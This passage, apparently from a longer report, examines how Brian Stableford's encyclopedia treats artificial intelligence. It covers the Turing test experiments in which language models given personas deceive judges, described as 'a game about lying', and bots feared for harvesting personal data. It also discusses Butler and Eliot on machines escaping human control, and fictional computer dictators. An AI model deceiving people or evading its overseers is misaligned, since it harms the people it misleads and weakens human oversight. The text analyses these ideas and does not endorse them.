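# Artificial intelligence and robots in Brian Stableford's encyclopedia Science Fact and Science Fiction

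## The encyclopedia and its author

The British novelist, critic and translator Brian Stableford (1948–2024) wrote all of the about 300 entries in *Science Fact and Science Fiction: An Encyclopedia* (Routledge, 2006). The encyclopedia describes how developments in science have influenced fiction and, to a lesser extent, how fiction has influenced science. Its entries run from "Acoustics" to "Zoology" and cover subjects including robots and artificial intelligence, meaning programs that duplicate aspects of intelligent thought.

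### Stableford's career

According to *Stableford, Brian M*, the entry on him in the multi-author Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Stableford took a degree in biology and a doctorate in sociology, and taught sociology from 1977 until 1988, when he turned to writing full-time. He made his first professional sale in 1965, at sixteen, and had written or edited more than 70 books when the online magazine Strange Horizons interviewed him in 2001.

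His novels of the 1970s were mostly space adventures in series. The Grainger books (1972–1975) follow a mercenary pilot from planet to planet, and the Daedalus Mission books (1976–1979) follow a spaceship crew seeking out Earth's lost colonies. Stableford used his training to invent strange but plausible ecologies for them, so intricate that they sometimes overwhelmed the plots, according to the multi-author encyclopedia. His more ambitious fiction grew out of *The Third Millennium* (1985), a mock history he wrote with David Langford. It covers the years 2000 to 3000 and centers on biotechnology, which he defended against popular alarm. The stories in *Sexual Chemistry* (1991) start from that history, and it underlies the six Emortality novels (1998–2002), about a society whose members live far longer than people do now. Langford recalls in Ansible's *Six and a Half Things You Didn't Know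 About Brian Stableford* that a local bookshop shelved *Sexual Chemistry* under popular science.

Besides novels, Stableford wrote history and criticism. *The Scientific Romance in Britain 1890–1950* (1985) is a study of the speculative tradition of H. G. Wells and Olaf Stapledon, which developed largely apart from American science fiction. He argued that a contemplative sense of wonder tended to distinguish British work from American. He received the Pilgrim Award in 1999 for his contributions to the study of science fiction. He later translated about a hundred volumes of French speculative fiction.

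By 2006, he had also been writing short reference entries on the history of scientific ideas in fiction for almost thirty years. He was a contributing editor to the 1979 and 1993 editions of the multi-author *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, and wrote 182,000 words of it. The whole first edition had about 730,000 words, according to the encyclopedia's article on itself, *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, The*. Cindy Stewart Kaag (2007), in *Reference Books*, a review column for librarians, noted that his entries there covered scientific topics from asteroids to evolution to nuclear power. But his degrees were in the life and social sciences, and he wrote about computers and robots as a well-read non-specialist.

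### Genre science fiction, the pulps and cyberpunk

In the broad sense, science fiction extrapolates from science and industry to imagine how people with new machines might change the material world, which is roughly how Literariness' *Introduction to Science Fiction* (2018) describes it. Genre science fiction is the narrower category of fiction that publishers have sold under that label, starting in American magazines with *Amazing Stories* in 1926. Wells wrote science fiction in the broad sense, but his best-known scientific romances came thirty years before the genre had a name or a market.

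The early genre magazines were pulps, cheap fiction magazines named after their coarse wood-pulp paper, and much of what they printed never appeared elsewhere. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Introduction to the First Edition* mentions writers active since 1926 whose work appeared only in magazines and anthologies, so a historian who reads only books will miss part of the record. Cyberpunk, a style of science fiction about computer networks, powerful corporations and bodies altered by technology, came much later, in the 1980s. Its best-known example is William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). *The Posthuman Ethos in Cyberpunk Science Fiction* (Goicoechea, 2008) describes cyberpunk as populated by cyborgs (living bodies combined with machine parts), clones and artificial intelligences.

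### How the book is built

The volume opens with an alphabetical and a thematic list of entries and a seven-page introduction. The entries take up 575 pages, the bibliography 12 and the index 140. The book has no illustrations. Stableford counted 460,000 words in the main text and 140,000 in the index. Entries range from 400 to 4,000 words. Randy Stafford (2023), who read all of them and reviewed the book on the readers' site LibraryThing, places "Robot" among the longer ones, along with "Sex", "Medicine", "War" and "Psychopathology".

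Most entries are about sciences, theories or inventions, but some are about people, including Galileo, Edison and writers such as Wells and Ursula K. Le Guin. Stableford defined his subjects broadly. "Telephone", for example, also covers other ways of communicating over a distance. Within an entry, an asterisk marks any word that is itself the title of an entry, so readers can move between related subjects without going back to the lists. The index includes the stories and novels that Stableford mentions. Readers can therefore look up a story and find the scientific subjects under which he discusses it. Writing in *Booklist* in 2007, Jack O'Gorman praised the decision to index these works.

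O'Gorman also remarked that the book is an encyclopedia of neither science fiction nor science. The University of Southern Indiana's catalogue classes it with reference works on science rather than with literary criticism, under the call number Q123 and the Dewey number 503.

Routledge closed its reference division before the book came out and printed only enough copies to fill advance orders, according to the bibliographic site Author Wars. The book cost $165. Stableford had planned a companion volume, *Folklore and Fantastic Literature*, but the closure ended that plan. He blamed the internet for making it so easy to look things up that printed reference books had become unprofitable. The same site later listed a paperback, from 2014 or 2015, at $54.95.

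### From the science to the story

Stableford had already worked on *The Science in Science Fiction* (1982) with Langford and Peter Nicholls. Eleven of its twelve chapters each take a theme, such as space flight, aliens or time travel, and examine how well the stories about it agree with real science. The last collects scientific errors in science fiction. The critic Neil Barron reported in *SFRA Review* that Stableford, in his introduction to the 2006 encyclopedia, said the older book started from science fiction to examine science, and that he had now taken the opposite approach. He begins with a science or a theory, tells its history, and then discusses its use in fiction.

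An author who starts from the stories and checks them against science ends up judging their accuracy. This invites the complaint that the novelist Gene DeWeese made about the 1982 book in *Science Fiction Review*, that Langford failed to distinguish writers who made mistakes out of ignorance from writers who broke the accepted theories on purpose. Starting from the science lets an author study what writers took from a theory, when they took it, and what they made of it, without judging accuracy. The publisher's description, which the e-book seller Perlego reprints, says the encyclopedia's goal is to study an "ongoing flow and counterflow of influences", including how fiction affects the way people see science.

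Stafford gives examples of ideas moving in both directions. The Omega Point, a supposed final state towards which the universe and its consciousness are evolving, began with the philosopher and priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and was then taken up by a series of scientists and novelists. Space travel arguably went the other way, from literary dreamers to engineers. Stableford gave the Omega Point an entry, but Stafford had the impression that he put little faith in it, so an idea's inclusion in the book does not show that Stableford believed in it.

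Artificial intelligence fits the scheme awkwardly, because writers imagined thinking machines more than a century before computer science existed. An unsigned blog post, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appears to be a shortened version of Stableford's entry. It names neither him nor the book, but it opens with a definition, proceeds through a long series of dated stories, and looks back on the twentieth century from shortly after its end. These features match the encyclopedia's 2006 date and the plan that reviewers describe, so Stableford is probably the author, though they do not prove it. For the introduction and the entry "Robot", this report relies on reviewers' accounts.

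### What reviewers made of it

Barron knew of no direct competitor. He granted that the 1993 edition of the multi-author encyclopedia had far more entries, but found that they usually lacked Stableford's "analytical rigor and detail". Average entry length supports his point about detail. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Introduction to the Second Book Edition* gives a total of more than 4,360 entries in about 1.3 million words, or some 300 words per entry, while Stableford's average is about 1,500. The comparison favours Stableford somewhat, since the larger work includes many short entries on individual authors. Stafford compared articles on the same subject and reached a similar result. He found the online edition's article on nanotechnology shorter than Stableford's, with much less about the theory and its history. Its article "Future War", which Stableford himself wrote, leaves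 out historical context that he included in the 2006 book, evidently because he had more space there.

Rob Latham, in the *Journal of the Fantastic in the Arts* (2007), also preferred Stableford's commentary to that of the multi-author encyclopedia, for its detail and its wider cultural and philosophical reach. He thought the new book replaced the few general works like it, including the 1982 volume. Apart from the price, he complained only that Stableford concentrated on genre science fiction and neglected the kinds of writing around its edges. This is a surprising fault in a historian of the scientific romance. The entry on artificial intelligence, if the blog copy is faithful, partly supports Latham's complaint. It begins with E. T. A. Hoffmann, Samuel Butler and George Eliot, none of them a genre writer, but from 1930 onwards nearly all of its examples are American genre stories. Stafford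 noticed some German and French works across the book, and regretted that Stableford wrote it before doing most of his French translations.

Kaag, a library director at Washington State University, judged the book as a reference tool. She liked having three ways to find a topic (the alphabetical list, the thematic list and the index), because readers of a purely alphabetical work have to guess at headings. She found the entries substantial and the bibliography comprehensive, and she too could think of nothing directly comparable. Her main reservation was the price. She thought school libraries might have to settle for Robert Bly's cheaper and much less scholarly *The Science in Science Fiction* (2005), while public and university libraries would want Stableford's book.

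Joan Gordon, who reviewed the book in *Science Fiction Studies* (2009), called it a necessity for any strong collection on science fiction. She described a student who wanted to know about nuclear weapons in fiction and found in the entry "Atom Bomb" the history of the weapon, the fears it aroused and a wide range of stories about it. She was also the most critical of the academic reviewers. Stableford wrote in his introduction that he chose people for the relevance of their work to science, not for their importance in the history of the genre, but Gordon did not think his selection followed this rule. Le Guin is the only woman with her own entry. The omission of Marie Curie is hard to defend under Stableford's rule, since she discovered radium. Stafford, who liked the book much more, was also surprised by some of the people in it, including the novelists Clifford D. Simak and Robert Silverberg.

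Gordon's objection is weaker for the entries on subjects, where Stableford could cite anyone. The blog copy of "Artificial Intelligence" mentions George Eliot, Leigh Richmond and Lisa Mason. Gordon also found little about games, although the publisher promises some coverage of film and video games in its description.

The highest praise came from the multi-author encyclopedia, whose entry on Stableford ranks the 2006 book and the Emortality novels together as the most sustained body of argument yet about science fiction and the sciences. Stableford had helped write and edit that encyclopedia for years, so the critic praising him was also a colleague.

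### One author

"Argument" is still the right word, because Stableford carries a view from one entry to the next. This is the main advantage of having a single author, as a team of contributors would probably not have pressed the same case under so many headings. According to Stafford, Stableford returns in many entries to what he calls the "Frankenstein complex", the habit of expecting the worst from any new technology, and attacks it as harmful. He also attributes the popularity of some subjects to their usefulness for melodrama.

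The drawback of single authorship is that the book has no other contributor to dispute Stableford's opinions. He chose the sciences, picked the stories that illustrate them and judged both. A reader who follows an asterisk from one entry to another and finds the same opinion may mistake his repetition for agreement between authorities. In the multi-author encyclopedia, contributors initial their entries, and two of them signed the one on Stableford.

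That work's editors have revised it online since 2011, and it reached seven million words in May 2024. Stableford died in February of that year, and his encyclopedia has had no second edition. It records what a well-informed critic thought about intelligent machines in 2006, when no program could yet hold a general conversation for long.

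## What counts as an intelligent machine

The entry *Artificial Intelligence*, in a blog copy that appears to be abridged, classes AI as a branch of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A thermostat is a simple cybernetic system, and so is a body that keeps its temperature steady. The SF Encyclopedia's article on cybernetics notes that, in this broad sense, most stories about robots, androids, computers and cyborgs are cybernetics stories. Science fiction writers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean the creation of artificial intelligence, which is only one of the problems cyberneticians study.

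*Science Fact and Science Fiction* defines AI as programs that duplicate aspects of intelligent thought. It says the limits of AI are hard to establish because intelligence itself is hard to define and describe. The definition has the same problem, since readers who do not know what intelligent thought is cannot use it to decide whether a chess program or a chatbot qualifies.

### The age of the term

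The copy states that computer scientists have used the term "artificial intelligence" since the 1970s, which is at least fifteen years too late. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon used it on 31 August 1955, when they proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the next summer. The word-history article *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025) quotes their proposal and cites the term in a Michigan newspaper from 1958 and the abbreviation "A.I." in a memo by Minsky from 1963. Jim Beall's essay *Artificial Intelligence* credits McCarthy with coining the term at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, but the proposal is a year older.

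The 1970s date better suits the use of "an AI" to mean a single machine mind, which the copy also notes. The earliest example of this sense in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Artificial Intelligence*, comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah* in 1969, and a Gardner Dozois story added the abbreviation in 1973. Edmond Hamilton had used the phrase in 1951, but for a robot's mental powers rather than the robot itself. Stableford wrote of "renegade artificial intelligences" in a 2006 story. He may have dated the term from the fiction he knew, but the sentence in the copy is about computer science, and the date is wrong for that field.

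The Dartmouth group was also more hopeful about definitions, assuming that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Fifty years later, the entry set no clear limits on the field because intelligence still had no such description.

### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) tried to avoid having to define "think". He thought that settling the word's meaning by common usage would amount to taking a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which tries to pass as the human. If judges cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. According to Stableford's encyclopedia, the rapid success of programs that specialized in mimicking conversation suggested that this test was "far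 too easy".

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He therefore expected the machines of about 2000 to win at least 30 percent of their games. A machine indistinguishable from a person would win 50 percent, because the judge could only guess. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures were a prediction and not the pass mark.

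The evidence available in 2006 did not support the entry. The best-known conversational program was still ELIZA, written in the 1960s, which followed simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Some users attributed human qualities to it, but that is a much weaker result than fooling a judge who is comparing it with a real person. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay published in The New Atlantis at about the same time as the encyclopedia, says of the programmers of the day that "they cannot pass his test". Specialists had not agreed that the test was easy, either. The foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008) describes a continuing dispute in which some critics thought it too easy, because human judges are fallible, and others thought it too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

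Whitby (1997) shared Stableford's low opinion of the test, arguing in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* that it had become a distraction for AI researchers as early as 1966. Unlike Whitby's criticism, the entry's depends on a program having passed the test.

Nearly twenty years after the encyclopedia appeared, Jones and Bergen ran a controlled version of Turing's game with ELIZA among the players and described it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The other programs were large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in very large amounts of writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the journal version of the study, with a further experiment.

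The participants were 126 students and 158 people paid to take part online. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose the one who seemed human. Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table covers 1,023 games and gives the percentage in which the judge took the program for the human.

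| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

GPT-4.5 with its persona did more than pass, since judges chose it over the real person almost three times in four. ELIZA clearly failed. Judges identified it correctly in 77 percent of games, seven percentage points too often to meet even Turing's forecast. This is strong evidence that the mimicry programs of the twentieth century had not already beaten the test.

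Even so, 23 percent is a high score for a set of simple rules from the 1960s, and it suggests that five minutes with an ordinary judge is not a demanding test. Some of ELIZA's wins may also be due to when the test was held. People who know modern chatbots expect a machine to be fluent and helpful, so they may mistake an evasive one for a bored human. Judges in 2006 had no such expectation, so ELIZA might have scored lower then.

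The results better support a different complaint, that the test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, yet without a persona it did no better. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high when the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate, and since the model was the same in both conditions, its intelligence cannot explain the difference. The judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, and one picked a witness as the human because of an error the witness had made. Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

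To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people for the journal version and made every game last fifteen minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of these games and LLaMa in 56 percent, while ELIZA's rate fell slightly to 17 percent. The extra time did not help judges detect the newer programs. Skill may matter more than time, since the most accurate judges in the five-minute games were those who typed nonsense or tried to override the program's instructions, though few thought of doing so.

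Changing the language has not helped judges either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected judges to recognize a language model in Finnish, but their final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly.

The entry was premature in calling the test "far too easy", since programs took 75 years to pass it. Stableford had better reason to doubt that a convincing conversation would prove a machine intelligent.

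### Chess and the need for several standards

*Science Fact and Science Fiction* also argues that specialist programs had become so good at chess that judging any candidate AI properly would require "a complex spectrum of standards". This was easy to defend by 2006. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it could do nothing else. People had thought of chess as a game for the intelligent, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could master it without the other abilities that good human players usually have.

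Chess and conversation both fail as measures of intelligence. Chess is exact and hard to bluff at, but it tests very little. Conversation can cover almost any subject, but the result depends on a judge who may be swayed by a typing error. Jones and Bergen defend the Turing test for its breadth. They argue that most AI tests are narrow and fixed, so a program may do well by having memorized the answers, while a human judge can change the subject and probe a weakness.

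Researchers have since moved towards the spectrum of standards that the entry called for. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people in 72,191 tests, covering six tasks: captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation, estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look. These tests still measure imitation. A system that scores well on every task has shown that it behaves like a person, but a machine might be intelligent without doing so.

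### Giant brains

The entry next discusses fiction writers who made what the copy calls the "tempting assumption" that intelligence increases with brain size, and so gave their thinking machines enormous brains. The copy lists three examples from 1930: Lionel Britton's play *Brain*, Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" and John Scott Campbell's "The Infinite Brain". HiLobrow's *RADIUM AGE AI* (2022) surveys machine minds in stories from about 1900 to 1935. Writers of that period had no modern computers to copy, and the brain was the only thinking apparatus they knew.

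By the middle of the twentieth century the giant brain was a cliché. Stableford's extreme example is Clifford D. Simak's "Limiting Factor" (1949), about an artificial brain that covers the whole surface of a planet. The story also undermines the cliché, because the builders have abandoned the brain for lacking the computing power they wanted. The pulps also had smaller machine minds, usually humanoid robots. Francis Flagg's "The Mentanicals" (1934) gives modest machines a society of their own.

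The assumption was tempting partly because it holds in some comparisons. *Bigger is smarter* (2007) reports that Robert Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicts intelligence across animal species, and that correcting for body size may be a mistake. The relation does not hold among close relatives. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* reports that Neanderthals' brains were 150 to 200 cubic centimetres larger than those of modern humans. It also reports that men have about 23 billion neurons in the neocortex and women about 19 billion, with no difference in average IQ.

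Language models have revived the question in another form. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion of them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish dialogues between humans from dialogues with an AI. Larger models and newer models generally did better, with clear exceptions to both patterns. Scale evidently helps, but developers also change their data and training methods between models, so such comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. Nor does a parameter count measure how much room a machine takes up. More machinery can mean more ability, as the writers of 1930 thought, but they were wrong to treat bulk as essential.

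### The threshold of consciousness

Later writers put a similar faith in computing power. As calculating machines improved in the late twentieth century, Stableford reports, the idea spread that they must eventually reach a threshold at which they would spontaneously become self-conscious, and that self-consciousness would turn their computing power into "authentic intelligence". He does not say in the copy whether he believed this himself.

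The idea was in print before the rapid progress that the copy credits with encouraging it. In Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer becomes conscious after engineers add enough components to it. George Zebrowski based a moral argument on a related idea in a 1977 review, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that artificial intelligences past a certain level of development must count as conscious beings, and that "to program them is slavery, to destroy them is murder".

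The threshold story assumes that enough computing power produces consciousness, and that a machine needs consciousness before it can be truly intelligent. Nobody has shown the first assumption to be true or false, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. The second now looks doubtful, at least if intelligence means the ability to do things that require thought in people. Language models acquired many such abilities gradually, over successive versions, without any recognized moment of awakening. Passing the Turing test does not settle whether a machine is conscious, and Dolan notes that the researchers warn against treating it as proof.

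### Stories in which machines fall short

If machines can cross the threshold, they need not lack anything that people have. Stableford accordingly writes that stories in which even sophisticated AIs lack some irreproducible part of human consciousness were "on the brink of extinction" by the end of the century. His one example is Lisa Mason's *Arachne* (1990), and he gives no count of such stories. The claim is therefore an impression, though it carries some weight because he had read so much science fiction.

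The belief persisted outside fiction. *artificial intelligence / AI* argued in 2025 that generative AI systems are not truly intelligent, have no actual knowledge of the world and cannot form abstractions. The copy mentions an older notion that AIs would never match the "mendacious flexibility" of the human mind, meaning its talent for lying, but in UC San Diego's article Jones describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be really good at it.

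The copy also calls stories about AIs as mere tools of cunning humans an endangered species, and cites Paul Di Filippo's "Agents" (1987), in which the AI is stolen property. In this respect, fiction was moving away from what actually happened. Language models fooled judges reliably only after researchers wrote them a character to play, and Bergen fears that people will send out bots to collect social security numbers, win votes or sell products.

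## Machines that overtake or rule people

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Stableford presents fictional thinking machines as a seemingly natural extension of "late eighteenth-century automata", clockwork figures that move by themselves. He credits these automata to engineers such as Jacques de Vaucanson, but Vaucanson showed his flute player and duck in Paris decades earlier, in the late 1730s.

The earliest story Stableford cites is E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), in which the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton, and goes mad when he discovers what she is. Stableford writes that such automata "presumably" had mechanical brains, but Olimpia hardly needs one to dance, sing and sigh. Nathanael mistakes her silence for depth, much as some users of ELIZA attributed human qualities to a program that followed a few simple rules. She is sinister because he misjudges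 her, not because she has superior intelligence.

### Butler's argument against machines

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a traveller in a hidden country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Stableford dates the novel correctly, but the idea was nine years older. In a 1901 preface to the novel, Butler recalls that he published the article "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863 and rewrote it for a London paper in 1865.

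The treatise in the chapter *The Book of the Machines* opens with a description of the earth as a hot, lifeless ball. An observer ignorant of science would have thought that consciousness could never arise there, yet it did. By the treatise's reasoning, a new kind of mind might also arise, perhaps from machines. The example shows only that the observer could be wrong. The same observer would also have failed to rule out countless things that never happened.

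The writer then denies that anyone can draw a line between mechanical and conscious action. A flesh-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour involves some consciousness, the higher machines may have the beginnings of it. If it doesn't, people descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones. But a blurred boundary can still separate different things, as dusk separates day from night. The second alternative also assumes that machines can have descendants as animals do.

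The writer insists that machines can reproduce and only appear to lack a reproductive system. In the following chapter, he argues that machines already help to make other machines, and that nobody says red clover cannot reproduce because it needs a bee. The comparison fails at an important point because engineers, unlike bees, design what they help to reproduce. They also decide whether to build each new machine at all, so a machine that worked against its makers would ordinarily have no successors. Butler acknowledged that machines depended on people in an earlier version of the argument, which appears in the online collection *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*. He wrote that they would need human help with birth, feeding and illness, and that if mankind ceased they would be "as badly off or even worse".

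The treatise then turns to the speed of machine development. Its writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, while machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand. He fears this rate of change, not any existing machine. But the progress had been in strength and precision, and a faster steam engine is not obviously closer to having a mind. He correctly expected the largest machines to shrink, as clocks had given way to watches. This trend is absent from the giant-brain stories written almost sixty years later.

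His last premise is that people will lose control of machines. He thinks human abilities cannot grow as fast, and that it will never be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". People may not need that trust if they can inspect machines, restrict them and switch them off. The writer's answer is that people should act "while we can still check it". He therefore wants to destroy the more advanced machines at once, although he admits that they are harmless. This accepts a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one. His argument also sets no natural limit on how many machines to destroy, and the Erewhonians settle on everything invented in the previous 271 years.

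This last part is the strongest, because it does not require machines to be conscious or alive. If they became capable enough to resist control, waiting for proof of danger could be a mistake. The analogies with potatoes and clover are much weaker, and Butler apparently meant them to be. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was ridiculing Darwin and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he would not name. He also included a second Erewhonian author, who argues that machines are extra limbs of the human body and no threat to it.

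Stableford writes that Butler "discussed" the idea that machines might win their independence and develop a civilization and culture of their own. "Discussed" is fair because it does not imply that Butler believed the idea. "Independence" is also fair, since the treatise includes the possibility of machines that hear signals without a human driver's ears. But the chapter contains little about machine culture beyond the suggestion that machines might develop a language as intricate as ours. Stableford also leaves out the satire and the proposal to destroy the machines, at least in the blog copy.

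### Eliot's unconscious successors

Stableford dates George Eliot's essay "Shadows of the Coming Race" to 1878. She finished the manuscript late that year, but Blackwood published the book containing the essay, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, in 1879. The essay's title recalls Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), about a superior people living underground.

The essay is a comic argument between the narrator and his friend Trost, who looks forward to machines doing all the unpleasant work. The narrator has watched a device at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones, and has heard of another that draws correct conclusions. He asks whether such machines will finally replace people. Trost answers that machines are extensions of the human body, which people must build, feed and supervise: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator points out that machines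 need less attention as they improve, and sees no reason why one could not eventually feed, repair and reproduce itself. Natural selection would then favour the machines over human beings, who would already be weak from idleness.

Eliot thus answered the objection that machines depend on people, which Butler had conceded in his early version. She also removed consciousness from the argument. Her narrator imagines a planet of beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock" that carry out work as complicated as human language with nobody there to experience it. Later writers who expected computers to become conscious at some threshold of power were adding a condition that Eliot had already shown the plot did not need.

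Her argument has its own gap, because even if machines could reproduce themselves, people might never build them, or might stop them. Trost also argues that better machines will give human minds more to do, and the narrator never refutes this. He replies that his feeble intellect makes it easier for him to imagine being surpassed. When Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator says that "nobody really holds them".

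Stableford calls the essay's speculations "anxious", which describes the narrator better than it describes Eliot. Suzy Anger's *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) also treats the speaker as a fictionalized narrator. Stableford also quotes a phrase about machines that deal with "the invisible, the impalpable, and the unimaginable". In the essay, these are micrometers and other measuring instruments, and the reasoning machine comes a few words later. Helen Small, in an article also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Eliot was more prescient about how people would debate AI than about the machines. The disagreement between Trost and the narrator supports her case, since people still disagree over whether AI is a tool that will always need them.

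### A better brain and a machine society

Stableford credits Edward Page Mitchell's "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879) with introducing the idea that an automaton might surpass its natural equivalent. In the story, a doctor gives a mentally disabled man a clockwork brain and turns him into a brilliant statesman. The machine is part of a human body, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* lists the story as an early example of a cyborg. Butler had described machines overtaking people well before Mitchell. Mitchell's contribution was to put the superior mind in one individual, whom others could meet and admire without suspecting anything.

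Francis Flagg's "The Mentanicals" (1934) again depicted machines as a group, this time as a society of modest machines. Stableford's phrase about machine civilization and culture fits this story better than it fits *Erewhon*. Eliot's narrator had come closer to the idea than *Erewhon* did, by imagining a parliament of machines with excellent manners.

### Campbell and the computer dictators

John W. Campbell Jr. wrote science fiction in the 1930s, some of it as Don A. Stuart, and from 1937 edited *Astounding*, the genre's leading magazine. According to Stableford, he explored the possibility of superior machines in detail in the Stuart stories. The idea that artificial intelligence was "eventually bound to outstrip human intelligence" then became central to his programme for hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science.

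Campbell's interest began before those stories. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* cites his "The Last Evolution" (1932) as an early treatment of machine intelligence as the end product of evolution. In "The Machine" (1935), published under his Stuart pseudonym, a benevolent machine leaves humanity because people who depend on it will stagnate. Machines in earlier pulp stories tended to go mad and attack their makers, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926). Campbell did not treat superior machines as necessarily hostile, so his belief alone cannot explain the tyrannical machines in later stories.

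Stableford's other explanation is the war. The American computers that became public after 1945 had military origins, and the best known, ENIAC, was designed to calculate artillery tables. He says writers imagined future AIs as vast and as having "a thoroughly military sense of order and discipline", and that stories of revolt against the "intolerant dictatorship of lordly computers" multiplied. The blog copy names none of these stories. The article *Computers* lists Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951), Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), but describes the machines in such stories as ruling "more-or-less benignly". Revolt against a kind machine is harder to justify than revolt against a cruel one, because the rebels must show that freedom is worth the comfort they give up. Stableford signed *Computers* with David Langford,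 so it is not an independent check on his account, even though the two disagree.

Stableford adds that AIs without a humanoid body were rarely benevolent in the postwar decade, with the exception of Junior in Fredric Brown's "Honeymoon in Hell" (1950), who works in mysterious ways. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives other exceptions. Mark Clifton and Frank Riley's *They'd Rather Be Right* (1954) strongly favours computers, and Isaac Asimov defended machine-run societies from 1950 onwards. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), the computers are linked machines with screens and keyboards in ordinary homes, very different from a giant with military discipline. Leinster's story and the Clifton and Riley novel both appeared in *Astounding*, so Campbell's own magazine published alternatives to the machine dictator.

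*Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computer stories, also found that pessimistic themes, in which technology leads mankind to extinction, did not seem to be in the majority. This does not necessarily contradict Stableford, since extinction is different from dictatorship and stories of revolt could multiply without becoming the majority. But Stableford gives no figures, and his account probably makes the period sound more uniformly fearful than it was.

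### Paradoxes and mentors

Two ideas made powerful machines less frightening. One was that they could not cope with a paradox such as "This statement is false." If the statement is true, it must be false, and if it is false, it must be true. A machine that has to settle on one answer before doing anything else will go back and forth forever, whereas a person can move on. Stableford reports that writers imagined permanent mental breakdowns of this kind, and that the notion eased the anxiety "for a while".

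A paradox was never much of a safeguard against a computer, because a programmer can make the computer abandon any calculation after a fixed number of steps, and can give it a third answer besides true and false. Disabling a computer can also endanger the people who depend on it. In Gordon R. Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (1951), a visitor to a weather station on Venus disables its computer with a paradox to win a bet, and then realizes that the computer controls the heating.

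In Henry Kuttner's "Ghost" (1943), a giant calculator breaks down without a paradox causing it. It suffers from manic depression, recovers with a psychiatrist's help, and then develops schizophrenia. In the copy, Stableford introduces the story as an exception to the rule that small AIs were humanoid robots. A giant calculator is not a small AI, which suggests that a sentence is missing.

The other comforting idea was that AIs would resemble gifted children. Stableford says the "prevailing opinion" of postwar science fiction was that they would combine innocence with extraordinary powers of calculation, and would badly need human mentors to explain emotion and social behaviour. He gives no titles here, but two novels listed in the article *Computers* as studies of machine self-awareness fit the description. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the computer Mike asks a technician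 to teach it which jokes are funny. In David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* (1972), a psychologist helps a new AI with its questions about people.

Human mentors offer better protection than paradoxes, because a machine that values human company has a reason to keep people alive and well. But if machines are like children, they may outgrow their mentors. A machine that learns quickly may soon have no more questions, and Eliot's narrator had already observed that machines need less attention as they improve.

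### Whose consensus?

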